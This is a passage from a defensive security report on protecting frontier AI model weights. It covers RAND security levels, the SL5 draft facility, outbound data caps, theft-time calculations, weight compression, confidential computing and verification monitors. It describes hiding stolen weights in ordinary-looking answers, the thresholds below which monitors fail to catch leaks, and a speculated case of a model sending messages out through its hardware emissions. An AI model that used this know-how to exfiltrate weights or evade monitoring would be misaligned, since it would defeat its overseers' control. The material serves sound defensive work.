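- With any code they like, on a machine whose total output stays below, for example, 1 percent of the size of the weights per year.
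- With any code and unlimited output, on a machine with no network connection or working ports, in a room that no electronic storage may enter or leave.

Reviewing functions is hard because even one that returns a single weight per request could expose the model's weights if someone called it a trillion times. RAND also warns that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, fit none of the three options because they need full access.

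RAND's rough limits are 100 people using the capped machines, 50 using the isolated ones and 20 making copies of the weights. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each copy. RAND also suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte per researcher, with at most 50 accounts. If everyone used the full quota, 600 gigabytes would leave each year, or 30 percent of a two-terabyte model instead of 1 percent.

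SL4 restricts what people can do more tightly, but doesn't lower the caps on how many people have access. With confidential computing, the key that decrypts the weights never leaves a protected part of the chip. That part runs only code audited and signed in advance, and the code outputs only the model's answers. The output cap, perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size per year, looks looser than SL3's, but it applies to every connection, not just some.

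At SL5, no person or group can read the weights of a model that is serving customers, because the weights are in the tamperproof box. Some researchers still have direct access to weights on the isolated network, always with a colleague present. RAND argues that tighter interfaces make it easier to decide how many people get access.

### RAND's urgent recommendations

In 2024, RAND told frontier developers to start with eight steps, none of which they had comprehensively carried out:

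- write a security plan aimed at theft of the weights
- gather all copies into a few monitored systems
- cut the number of people with access
- harden the interfaces to the model
- start an insider programme
- build several layers of defence
- hire outside attackers who can imitate real ones
- adopt confidential computing

Most of these steps come from the SL3 benchmark, and confidential computing comes from SL4. In effect, RAND was telling developers to reach SL3 and start on SL4.

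A company has to gather the copies early because it cannot guard or monitor a copy it doesn't know about. Cutting access helps against outsiders as well as insiders, since an outsider could hijack the account of any employee with access.

Confidential computing was the hardest of the eight, but the experts overwhelmingly agreed on its importance. Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, and confidential computing also protects them while the model is running. In mid-2024 it was not ready for production use on AI chips, and existing versions did not protect against physical attacks on the chip.

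### How long it takes, and who has to help

RAND said that many organisations already had much of the lower levels in place, and that developers could carry out most of the urgent steps within about a year if they prioritised them. The measures needed against the strongest states might take five years. RAND never published a timetable for each level. It described SL5 as "currently not possible" and said that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

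Government help becomes useful at SL4, where RAND would like counterintelligence agencies to help monitor staff with direct access. At SL5, government help is probably necessary. A company cannot easily find out which chip makers a foreign intelligence service has compromised, so RAND wants security agencies to supply a short list of trusted ones. It also recommends asking the agencies how to make the boxes tamperproof.

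These estimates date from 2024. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more optimistic about one kind of facility. It concludes that developers could build secure sites for running models today with proven technology, if the software is fixed, connections are limited and few people can enter. Such a site might suit a national security agency or an emergency service, but it wouldn't work for a chatbot that changes every few weeks. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so this is engineering judgement, not experience with a finished site. The conclusion is compatible with the 2024 view, which was about internet-connected systems.

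In 2024, RAND generally advised developers to finish one security level before spending money on the next. It made an exception for developers that had to climb several levels within a few years, advising them to start early on whatever takes longest. AI has moved fast enough since then that the exception probably applies to every frontier developer. Comer and Young (2026) question the level-by-level approach in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a presentation of RAND work. They conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside", and favour a custom, single-purpose building, which they compare to a factory.

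Thiergart and colleagues aim for SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the first version of their draft starts with buildings, hardware and staffing. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to get there. Nevo was also the lead author of the 2024 report, which had already called it unlikely that anyone would do the necessary work unprompted.

### What a level does not guarantee

A company can carry out every measure on the SL3 list and still fall short of SL3, because the level is defined by which attackers the system would stop. An auditor can check that the cameras and the insider programme exist, but has to use judgement to decide whether they would stop a crime syndicate. Now that such groups use AI, the measures listed for SL3 in 2024 may already stop fewer of them.

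The benchmarks are also preliminary. As with the attack scores, RAND's experts agreed much more about the lower three levels than about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The experts also found it easier to agree on which measures to list than on which ones contributed most to security.

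Averaging across measures would be misleading, because an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose there are ten independent routes to the weights. Nine have a 1 percent chance of success, and the tenth, perhaps through a forgotten copy, has a 50 percent chance. The chance that at least one works is about 54 percent. Closing the first nine completely would reduce the risk only to 50 percent, while cutting the tenth to 1 percent would reduce it to about 10 percent. A developer with SL4 buildings and SL2 staff vetting is therefore much closer to SL2 than to SL3.

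The levels cover only weights, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues created a separate five-step scale for algorithmic insights, with 44 attack routes of its own. A company could do well on one scale and badly on the other.

RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. When Thiergart assigned a level to developers in 2025, she called it her own estimate and said developers do not publish their levels. A certificate would need requirements precise enough for an auditor to check. IAPS found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres and asked governments to develop one in phases, starting with current best practice.

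RAND has begun work on a standard for SL3. The programme for *Securing AI Data Center* (2026), a July workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, lists a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre called "RAND SL3 Standard". The workshop was part of NIST's own effort to develop standards for AI data centres. SL3 is a sensible place to start, because it is the first level that deals with insiders and the highest on which the experts roughly agreed. But anyone who turns the benchmark into a standard has to settle questions that RAND left open in 2024, such as how much an outside test must cover and whether the cap of 50 people is a rule or an example.

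Someone would also have to check that developers meet the requirements. RAND has outlined three ways to organise this: the government could enforce standards on developers of high-risk models, the government could authorise developers for federal use, or an industry consortium could certify its members.

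## What would a facility built to resist the strongest states look like?

Nobody has yet announced a working SL5 facility, so the best description of one is the draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. It is a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use. A finished site would also need most of the ordinary high-security controls, which this first version leaves out. Security chiefs at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, as did a former cybersecurity director of the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), but they did not necessarily endorse all of it.

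### From the fence to the racks

A visitor would first come to a fence, then the building's entry checks, and then a controlled area around the Red Zone. These outer layers exist mainly to help guards notice intruders before they reach the Red Zone. Every machine with a network path to protected information has to be inside a Red Zone. Reception and ordinary offices can be in the same building, in Black Zones, which have no network path to that information.

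The Red Zone follows ICD 705, the US directive for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous shell that muffles sound so nobody outside can follow a conversation. It has no windows unless a safety code requires them, and those must stay shut and be shielded. Every duct, pipe and cable through the shell is a possible gap. An intelligence office needs only lighting and air conditioning, but a large AI cluster can use as much electricity as a town and needs plumbing to carry away the heat. Thiergart and colleagues suspect that ICD 705 needs an update for AI data centres, and they have not settled how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share.

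People enter and leave through a mantrap, a small chamber whose second door opens only once the first has closed. Sensors check that nobody has slipped in behind someone else. As in RAND's benchmarks, phones stay outside and nobody is ever alone with the machines. The draft also bans cameras, microphones and video calls.

Working computers give off faint radio signals, and their power use varies with what they are doing. The Red Zone therefore has radio shielding and its own power conditioning, which stops anyone from reading the machines' activity off the power line. Racks that hold weights get a second shielded enclosure, rated to reduce signals from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The shielding is meant to stop eavesdroppers, but also to stop an advanced model from sending messages out, which it might do by varying its hardware's emissions.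 Whether every such rack needs the full 100 decibels is still an open question.

Guards have 15 minutes to respond to an alarm if the secrets are in an approved safe and 5 minutes if they are not. A running cluster can't be put in a safe, so the 5-minute limit presumably applies. A fast portable drive writes about three gigabytes a second, so copying a two-terabyte model takes about 11 minutes. A thief could finish within the 15-minute limit but not the 5-minute one, and would also need access to unencrypted weights.

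A government official normally accredits rooms of this kind. In the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager does it, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives any meaningful assurance. It probably gives less than government accreditation, because the person accrediting the room works for the company, which wants the building open on time.

### The network inside

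The protected network has no connection to the internet or to the company's other systems, but it can cover several sites. Thiergart said in 2025 that frontier engineers would not move to the desert to be near a data centre. Under the draft, they could stay in San Francisco, work in a hardened office and reach the computers over an encrypted line. This is at best a loose air gap, because if the line runs through fibre that the company doesn't guard, only encryption separates the network from the outside world.

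Researchers do most of their work outside the weight enclaves, in the wider part of the network. The enclaves run only signed code, and a hardware cap limits how much data can leave each one. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, but Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether it needs its own rack, room or building.

Data from outside arrives in a staging area that is physically separate from everything else. Software screens it for poisoned training data and hostile instructions, and people review what the software flags. According to the draft, even the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

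The public cannot reach any part of this network, so a developer could not sell access to a model from inside it. The design is meant for a company close to automating its own AI research, which would increasingly get the model's value from internal use. If the company also wanted to sell access to the same model, it would need another copy of the weights somewhere less isolated, and a thief would target that copy instead.

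### One experiment, from idea to result

Suppose a researcher thinks a change to fine-tuning would make the company's protected model better at long calculations. The draft gives no timings, so most of those below are guesses.

1. **Getting to a desk.** The mantrap takes a few minutes. Unless the researcher has the highest of five staff clearances, someone who does must escort them all day, because every terminal on the network is in a Red Zone. As written, the rule means that a research office must either clear nearly everyone to the top tier or employ a lot of escorts.
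2. **Fetching data.** The researcher wants a public set of mathematics problems. Downloading it would normally take a minute. Screening might take hours, or days if the software flags something. The researcher also can't look things up on the live web from this desk.
3. **Trying the idea on a less capable model.** This goes at nearly normal speed. In the wider network, code that hasn't passed full human review can run on a confined machine with limited privileges, and an AI agent could try 50 variants overnight.
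4. **Getting the code into the enclave.** Results from small models don't always carry over to large ones, so the researcher needs a run on the protected model. Reviewers have to test the program with a hostile state in mind and then sign it. RAND's rule for code that handles the weights adds a wait of at least 24 hours.
5. **Starting the run.** Two people must authorise it, including at least one with the top clearance. This takes minutes if they are free.
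6. **Reading the results.** Software in the enclave reduces the output to scores and totals before it leaves. If the run fails and the researcher didn't record the number that would explain why, they have to write new code and return to step 4.

Research code rarely works the first time. On an ordinary cluster, a researcher who needs ten attempts, half an hour apart, can finish in a day. If each change has to wait 24 hours, the same work takes at least ten days. The researcher can submit several versions at once or work on something else while waiting, so the lab slows down less than any single project does.

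The delay would be worse for automated research, because AI agents could otherwise try a new version every few minutes. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a workaround in which the protected model stays in the enclave and sends out high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models in the wider network would carry out. This depends on the weaker models being good enough to follow the plans.

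*Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to a lab's chief information security officer, argues that rushed security projects hurt productivity much more than ones prepared early. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects that on the current path AI research will become automated before anyone reaches SL5, so a late rush looks likely. The institute hosts the task force that wrote the draft.

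### Links between sites

All traffic between sites passes through at least two hardware encryptors in series, each from a different manufacturer. The NSA calls this the "Rule of Two". If one maker's product has a flaw or a hidden backdoor, the attacker still has to break the other maker's encryption. Each encryptor needs certification at Level 3 or higher under FIPS 140-3, the US standard for encryption equipment. Government contractors can get a better class of encryptor, certified by the NSA, but a private developer would need the government's cooperation to get one.

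For short distances, the draft also requires hardened, alarmed conduit around any cable that carries enclave traffic out of the Red Zone. This is stricter than the rules for intelligence facilities, which require such conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

No network link may directly join two enclaves. Anything too large for the outbound cap has to travel on encrypted drives under physical protection. This is manageable for moving a finished model, but training a model across enclaves is much harder because the chips have to keep exchanging information about how to change the weights.

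In a common arrangement, each group of chips processes different data and computes an adjustment to every weight. The groups then combine their adjustments before the next step. A full set of adjustments can be as large as the model, or two terabytes for a model with a trillion weights. If a step takes 20 seconds, the sites would have to exchange that much data 4,320 times a day. A link fast enough for this traffic could also transmit stolen weights in 20 seconds.

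Couriers can easily carry two terabytes, but not every 20 seconds. Thiergart and colleagues mention one speculative alternative, in which sites exchange drives once a day during reinforcement learning, the stage when a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Much of that stage is spent generating attempts, which the sites could do separately. But each site would learn from an increasingly outdated copy of the model, and nobody knows whether this would work well enough for frontier models.

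If distributed training proves infeasible, a developer that can't get enough electricity at one site would have to train a smaller model, wait for more power or accept weaker security. The rule could change, because experts are still being consulted on whether any long-distance link can resist a leading state, even with several encryptors.

### What the NSA's warning changes

On 2 December 2026, NSA (2026) warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. It told operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. It added that adversaries already collect encrypted data, hoping to decrypt it later.

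The warning did not mean that encryption had collapsed. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports a joint statement by the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices that the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a security newsletter, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on 5 December that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the US post-quantum standards were unaffected, but did not name the affected algorithms.

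Days before the NSA's warning, however, Anthropic published a result that weakens the mathematics behind two of the replacement standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the method does not break either standard in practice, but that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run.

The SL5 design's two encryptors from different makers protect against a flaw in one product, but not against a flaw in an algorithm that both products use. If both agree on keys in the same way, one mathematical discovery could defeat both. The draft requires different suppliers but not different algorithms, and developers would be wise to require both. A state could also record the traffic now and decrypt it years later. The cap keeps the weights off these lines, but research code and results cross them.

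The warning strengthens the case for the rule about physical drives. Staff can encrypt a drive with a secret key and deliver the key separately, so they don't need public-key algorithms, which the NSA wants operators to list and replace.

Digital signatures may be the bigger worry. Anyone who could forge one might be able to run their own program next to the weights. AI chips check their built-in software against keys the manufacturer embedded in the hardware. The NSA warns that such mechanisms may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and that a bad choice could mean replacing the hardware. Otto reports that the NSA, in its advisory, considers being able to replace an algorithm at least as important as the algorithm's strength. A developer that wants an SL5 site by 2028 therefore has to negotiate the signature algorithm, and how it can be replaced, with its chip supplier before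 the chips are made.

### A building that only runs finished models

In August 2026, RAND proposed a secure inference data center, a simpler kind of SL5 facility. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, connects them through data diodes and uses formal verification to check the rules for passing messages between them.

A typical data diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. The receiving side has no light source, so it can't send anything back, even if an attacker controls all of its software. In a simple layout, questions would come in through one diode and answers would go out through another. One-way links make hacking harder, because an intruder usually needs to see how a system responds. They also make ordinary networking harder. Computers normally confirm each piece of data they receive, but they can't do this across a diode,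 so the sender has to add redundant data or send everything several times.

A diode controls only the direction of traffic. The outgoing diode would carry weights as easily as answers, so something has to check what passes through it. Formal verification could prove, for example, that a component passes on only certain kinds of message. Such proofs are hard for large programs, so RAND would include only the features the task needs and design them from the concept down to the circuits. Even then, a proof covers only the rules the engineers thought to write down, and it assumes that the manufacturer built the chip as designed.

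| | SL5 draft | RAND's inference centre |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Research, training, internal use | Running a finished model |
| Software | Changes after testing and signing | Fixed |
| Connections | Encrypted links between sites | Few, through one-way diodes |
| Likely users | A company automating AI research | National security agencies, emergency services, pilot projects |
| Main obstacle | Unsolved problems with links, chips and vetting | Nobody has built one yet |

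Running a finished model is easier to secure than training one, mainly because so little changes. Staff bring the weights in once and never need to take them out. They can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights and regularly check the weights against it to detect tampering. During training, the correct weights change every few seconds, so subtle sabotage is harder to spot because there is no fixed copy to compare them with. Engineers can spend months examining one program that answers questions, but a research team may rewrite its training code several times a day. Training also produces checkpoints as large as the model, while an answer is a few kilobytes of text.

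The people who run such a site don't need to see inside the model, but researchers often do. In 2025, Thiergart considered it an open question whether inference could continue at SL5 at all. RAND later concluded that it could, at least for a small number of users who can accept the restrictions.

However, RAND's centre can protect a model only from the day it arrives, which is after training. If the weights spent six months in an ordinary cluster before then, a state may already have a copy.

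Nevo had recommended a similar order in 2025, starting with small government pilots that run models but don't train them from scratch. The pilots would test the security technology, and could also house models in an emergency if they were found after training to need the strongest protection. Nevo wrote that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a leading state's top-priority operations. RAND's claim about what developers can build today is consistent with this, because the centre it describes gives up much of that use.

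### Would it keep out a top state?

Some people who plan around SL5 hope for more protection than RAND's cautious definition describes. They want a leading state's best attempt to have an 80 or 90 percent chance of failing over two years. Even at 80 percent, the attacker's chance of success must average less than 1 percent a month, while the site replaces broken chips, admits contractors, hires people and signs new code.

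Some security practitioners think it is hopeless to protect a file that people use every day from the strongest states. In their view, RAND's measures don't address standard espionage techniques, and adding more measures wouldn't be enough. They also expect companies to refuse the isolation and supply-chain rules, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. The draft may contain examples of this, such as accreditation by the company itself and an air gap that includes long-distance links, though it lists both as unresolved.

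The usual reply to critics is that SL5 is meant to resist only an OC5 operation, not a state that considers the theft as important as its own survival. This is a fair reading of RAND's definition, but it may not answer the criticism for long. Thiergart and colleagues expect SL5 to protect models that can automate AI research, with major geopolitical consequences. A state might well spend more than the $1 billion that OC5 assumes to steal such a model, and some supporters of SL5 accept that developers would soon need something stronger.

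Nobody has tested a complete SL5 site, so there is no direct evidence either way. The nearest comparison is government facilities for secret information. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a large number of secret files out of an NSA site in Hawaii. The site's walls didn't stop him because he was allowed to be inside. The draft's rules on two-person presence and outbound data would make it much harder to take model weights the same way. But the draft expresses doubt that private vetting can reliably catch a foreign agent, and using such an agent is the route where a state has the greatest advantage.

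The design looks strong against theft over the network, since a hardware cap still works after an attacker has compromised the software. It is much weaker against planted staff and tampered chips. A promise of 80 percent protection for two years therefore has little support, though the claim that no set of measures could work is also unproven.

Thiergart argues more modestly that strong security would at least make attacks much more expensive. It could also make them slower, which may be enough to protect a company's lead. If the best closed models are less than a year ahead of open ones, a thief who needs two years gets an outdated model. Delay is less useful against misuse, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is still dangerous when it is outdated. Developers of such models also need a plan for responding to a theft. Few companies will want to discuss one, because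 doing so means admitting that their security might fail.

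## Can a limit on outgoing data stop the weights from leaving?

An outbound limit, the hardware cap on how much data can leave a system, works because a model's weights are much larger than the answers people want from it, which are mostly short text. If every cable out of the building is too slow to carry the weights in any useful time, an attacker who controls every computer inside still can't send them out over the network. Unlike most security controls, this limit works even if nobody notices the break-in.

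Ryan Greenblatt made an early case for the idea in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He estimated about a 25 percent chance that an upload limit could cheaply leave thieves no option but a physical break-in, and about a 60 percent chance that it would at least be a useful line of defence.

### How long a theft would take

The time a thief needs to copy the weights out over a capped connection is

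T = (P × q) / (b × f)

where P is the number of parameters (another word for weights), q is the number of bits that store each one, b is the cap in bits per second, and f is the share of the traffic that the thief can use unseen. Setting f to 1 gives the worst case, in which the thief has the whole connection.

A model with 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. Stealing it would take about 93 days at 1 megabit per second, but only about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data centre link.

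Suppose the same model serves customers 1 million tokens a second. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) counts a token as about 17 bits, the number needed to pick one entry from a vocabulary of 100,277. This is an upper bound, since predictable text needs fewer bits. At 17 bits per token, the cap must be at least 17 megabits per second. A thief using all of that capacity could take the weights in about 5.4 days, but this would block every customer's answers, and customers would complain. A thief who can use only 1 percent of the traffic unnoticed needs about 545 days.

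Thieves can also shrink the weights before sending them, which shortens every figure in proportion.

| Cap and share used | 8 bits per weight | 2 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second, all of it | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 100 seconds |
| 17 megabits per second, all of it | 5.4 days | 1.4 days | 16 hours |
| 1 megabit per second, all of it | 93 days | 23 days | 12 days |
| 17 megabits per second, 1 percent of it | 545 days | 136 days | 68 days |

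The last column is plausible for a thief, who can repair the damage from compression with extra training, whereas a company needs its compressed model to run well straight away. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cut a small open model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After retraining on about 0.01 percent as much text as the original training used, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had fallen only from 56.5 to 54.9.

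A model with 7 billion weights did much worse, falling from 70.5 to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits, though it got only a twentieth of the repair training. The paper also raises the possibility of compression by a factor of 100 or more. That figure is based on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals in a larger model, but the researchers didn't test that model. Nobody has published a test on a frontier model, so a developer choosing a cap should probably assume one or two bits per weight.

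Compression also weakens caps expressed as a share of the weights' size. Under RAND's SL4 cap of perhaps 5 percent a year, a full copy at 16 bits per weight would take 20 years to leave, but a copy compressed to one bit per weight is 6.25 percent of that size and could leave in 15 months.

### Research fits under a cap better than customer service

Suppose 1,000 researchers each read 100,000 tokens of a model's output every day, about the length of a short book. If outgoing data were capped at just that amount, at 17 bits per token, a thief would need almost 13 years to send out the one-terabyte model, or about 19 months if they compressed it to one bit per weight.

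Limiting outgoing data is far harder when the model serves the public. Rinberg (2026), in *text compression can help secure model weights*, guesses that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is also about a terabyte. A cap high enough to serve customers would then let the weights leave in about a day. These guesses are rough and based on public token counts, and one reader of the post put both numbers at between one and ten terabytes. Greenblatt had hoped that a top model's compressed lifetime output might be smaller than its weights. If Rinberg is roughly right, a big provider's output would exceed the size of the weights within weeks, even after tenfold compression.

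Thiergart and colleagues base the SL5 draft's cap on the assumption that the protected models are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and they call for other controls where this is false. The assumption fits a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research, but it could fail even there if thousands of AI agents outside the cap read the model's output all day, since agents read much faster than people.

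Weights can be stolen faster if the model sends out images and sound as well as text. Brown and colleagues consider a thief who wants a model with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, and who hides data in a tenth of everything that 200,000 fake customer accounts receive. On their assumptions, the theft would take about 6,000 days if each account receives ten pages of text a day, about 118 days if it also receives one image a day, and 6 days if half an hour of speech is added to that. Compressing the weights 32-fold would cut these times to 188 days, 4 days and under 5 hours.

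A slower theft gives the defender more days in which to notice it. If the defender has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing each day, the text-only theft succeeds about 0.25 percent of the time without compression and 83 percent with it. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the systems that make images and speech, so that the language model's cap doesn't have to allow for those large files.

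### Ways to save outgoing data

The less data the legitimate work needs to send, the lower the developer can set the cap. The easiest way to send less is to leave out data that nobody outside needs. Customers already have their own prompts, so only the answers need to leave. If the model writes several drafts and picks the best, the rest can stay inside. Thiergart and colleagues would also strip out the model's intermediate reasoning, and would put any system that needs a lot of the model's output inside the boundary with the model.

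Greenblatt proposed compressing the remaining text with a weaker model, one whose theft the developer could tolerate. A copy of the weak model runs on each side of the cap and predicts the strong model's answer token by token. The strong model's side then sends only the information needed to correct the predictions. A token to which the weak model assigned probability p takes about −log₂(p) bits to send, so a token with a 90 percent probability takes 0.15 bits and one with a 1-in-1,000 probability takes about 10.

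In a small experiment for Greenblatt's post, Fabien Roger reduced the data needed per token to less than 1 bit, using small models with the randomness in their answers turned off. At 1 bit per token, a service that produces a million tokens a second needs only a 1-megabit-per-second connection, which raises the worst case from 5.4 days back to 93 days.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested more realistic text. Ordinary file compression reduces most text to about a third of its size. Their method reduced real chatbot conversations to about a tenth, using small add-ons that tune the weak model to topics such as medicine. When they let the strong model reword its answers as briefly as possible, those to mathematics and coding problems shrank to 3 or 4 percent of their original size.

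Their most extreme method sends ten bits. The weak model attempts a problem, asks ten yes-or-no questions about its own attempt, and revises it after the strong model answers. This fixed 23 to 72 percent of the problems that the weak model got wrong and a stronger one got right on the easier tests, but only 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones. Much of the gain came from the weak model checking its own work, since it did nearly as well on several tests when it answered its own questions. Rinberg says the method isn't ready for production.

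### Where the cap has to sit

A limit set in software on the model's own servers gives little protection, because an attacker who takes over the servers can remove it. The limit has to be set on a separate device at the boundary, one that can't be reprogrammed from inside. Thiergart and colleagues leave each developer to choose the limit according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

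Greenblatt sketched a data centre with one entrance, through which every cable and person passes. The outgoing cable would be physically unable to carry data faster than the permitted rate. Splitters on the fibre would feed several independent counters, some made from unusual hardware so that one hidden backdoor couldn't compromise them all. Incoming data, which is usually much larger, could arrive on separate one-way cables. The counters would have to count everything that leaves, including message headers and engineers' remote maintenance sessions. The timing of messages can also carry data.

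The cap also has to apply to the site's total outgoing traffic. If a developer allows each of 10,000 servers to send 1 megabit per second, the site can send 10 gigabits per second. An attacker who controls all the servers can send a different slice of the weights from each and get the full set out in 13 minutes.

### Checking that the answers are only answers

The cap fixes b in the formula. A developer can also reduce f by making it harder to hide stolen data in the model's ordinary-looking answers (steganography). For example, a thief who controls the server can send "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1 wherever either word would fit. The answer still reads normally, and an accomplice posing as a customer decodes it.

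*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check for this. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can work out which token should have come next. In their design, a trusted log records each prompt, answer and seed, and an isolated verification server re-runs a random sample. Checking an answer takes much less computation than writing it, because a model can process a finished text in one pass.

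But honest servers don't reproduce their answers exactly. AI chips add numbers in slightly different orders from run to run, and the rounding errors occasionally change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. About 2 percent of tokens therefore have more than one acceptable choice, and a thief can hide data in those choices.

For an open model with 30 billion weights, they calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the text's capacity without setting off the check, which slows a theft more than 200-fold. In the running example, the theft would take about three years instead of 5.4 days, or about four and a half months at one bit per weight. They expect real thieves to be slower than this bound allows.

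Turning the check into a usable alarm proved harder. The 2025 paper gives its false-alarm rate as 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. Even the lower rate would mean a false alarm about once every 20 answers of 500 tokens each. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the 2025 rule as a simple alarm that goes off at the first token classed as dangerous. This alarm missed the simpler of two attacks entirely and went off on nearly all honest traffic. The 2025 paper had deliberately left open how to combine the scores of many tokens, so this tested only one crude way to use the rule.

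Their own monitor combines evidence across answers in a running score, which starts at 1, rises after an answer with a suspicious mismatch and falls after one without. An alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 1 percent however long the monitor runs, provided the traffic resembles the honest traffic used to calibrate it.

The monitor caught every simulated thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knows the seed can hide data only at near ties, where honest servers also make errors. On one model, the monitor caught such a thief at 0.026 bits per token. On another, whose honest errors were more varied, it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

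At that rate, a service producing a million tokens a second would take more than eight years to leak the one-terabyte model, or about a year if each weight were reduced to one bit. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit in about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each, and a thief who already had an encrypted backup would need only the key.

Both methods also depend on the attacker not having reached certain parts of the system. If an attacker can choose the seeds, alter the log or predict which answers the server will check, the protection mostly disappears. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues suggest almost completely isolating the verification server, which is easier than isolating the servers that customers use.

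### What Anthropic has deployed

Crouse (2025) reports in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that Anthropic announced limits on outbound traffic on 22 May 2025, along with its Claude Opus 4 model. Anthropic lists "egress bandwidth controls" among the measures it took to protect the weights from non-state attackers, together with two-person authorisation and controls on what software staff computers can run. The company expected the limits to become tight enough over time that a thief would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed. That implies they weren't yet that tight in May 2025.

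Limiting outgoing data is harder when a model serves customers as well as researchers, as it does at Anthropic. The company's *Risk Report* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.6 as both the model its staff used most at the time and a product sold to the public. A cap on outgoing data from the machines that serve the public has to leave room for all the customers' answers, however little the researchers need.

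Keri Warr of Anthropic co-authored both verification papers and the compression paper. The company is evidently interested in these methods, but that doesn't show it uses them on live traffic.

### How a cap fails

A limit on outgoing network data doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. Greenblatt accepted this and wanted guards to search and scan everyone who leaves. The SL5 draft requires encrypted drives for large transfers, which makes the guards' job a little harder. They would sometimes see drives leave for legitimate reasons, and a thief with convincing paperwork could take advantage of that.

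Capping each site's outgoing data protects the weights less when several sites hold a copy. If 20 sites each have a 1-megabit connection, an attacker inside all of them can take a twentieth of the weights from each and finish in under five days instead of 93. Greenblatt suggested regularly rearranging the weights, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces copied at different times wouldn't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could easily undo this for a single layer, though recovering a whole model looked much harder. They had more success with a hidden watermark that records where and when each copy was made. The watermark survived further training, but they didn't test it against deliberate removal. It can't prevent a theft, but the developer could use it to work out which site to investigate.

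Insiders can raise the cap, because someone must be able to change it when traffic grows or engineers need to move a large file quickly. If an administrator opens a 10-gigabit-per-second connection for 15 minutes of maintenance, the whole one-terabyte model can leave in that time. A connection whose hardware can't go faster is safer than a software setting, because someone would have to visit the building and replace the hardware to raise the limit.

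Some valuable models are small enough to be stolen despite a cap on outgoing data. A company may adapt a published model to its own purposes by training a small set of extra weights, often only 10 to 200 megabytes. Rinberg estimates that a cap loose enough for a team of about 20 AI researchers would let those extra weights out in between 20 minutes and 8 hours. Shrinking a model to make it cheaper to run creates the same problem, because the smaller model is easier to steal and also attracts more customers, which requires a looser cap.

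## Can chips keep weights secret from the people who run them?

An outbound limit makes weights slow to steal, and encryption can make a stolen copy useless. But AI chips can't compute with encrypted numbers at a practical speed, so the weights have to be readable in the chip's memory while the model runs. On an ordinary server, an administrator or an intruder who has taken over the operating system can read that memory. The problem is worse when a developer rents its machines, because the administrators then work for another company.

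Confidential computing is meant to shut all of these people out. The hardware closes off part of its memory even to the machine's operator, and the developer releases the decryption key only to a machine that has passed a series of checks. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, introduced the feature with its Hopper generation of GPUs and has kept it in the two generations since, Blackwell and Rubin. Because NVIDIA keeps much of the design secret, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) worked out how the feature operates on the H100, a Hopper GPU, partly by intercepting messages between the chip and its software.

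### From a factory key to an encrypted answer

1. At the factory, NVIDIA burns a secret key into each GPU. Every chip has a different key, nobody can change it, and only a security processor inside the chip can read it. This stops an attacker from passing off a fake GPU, or software that imitates one, as real.
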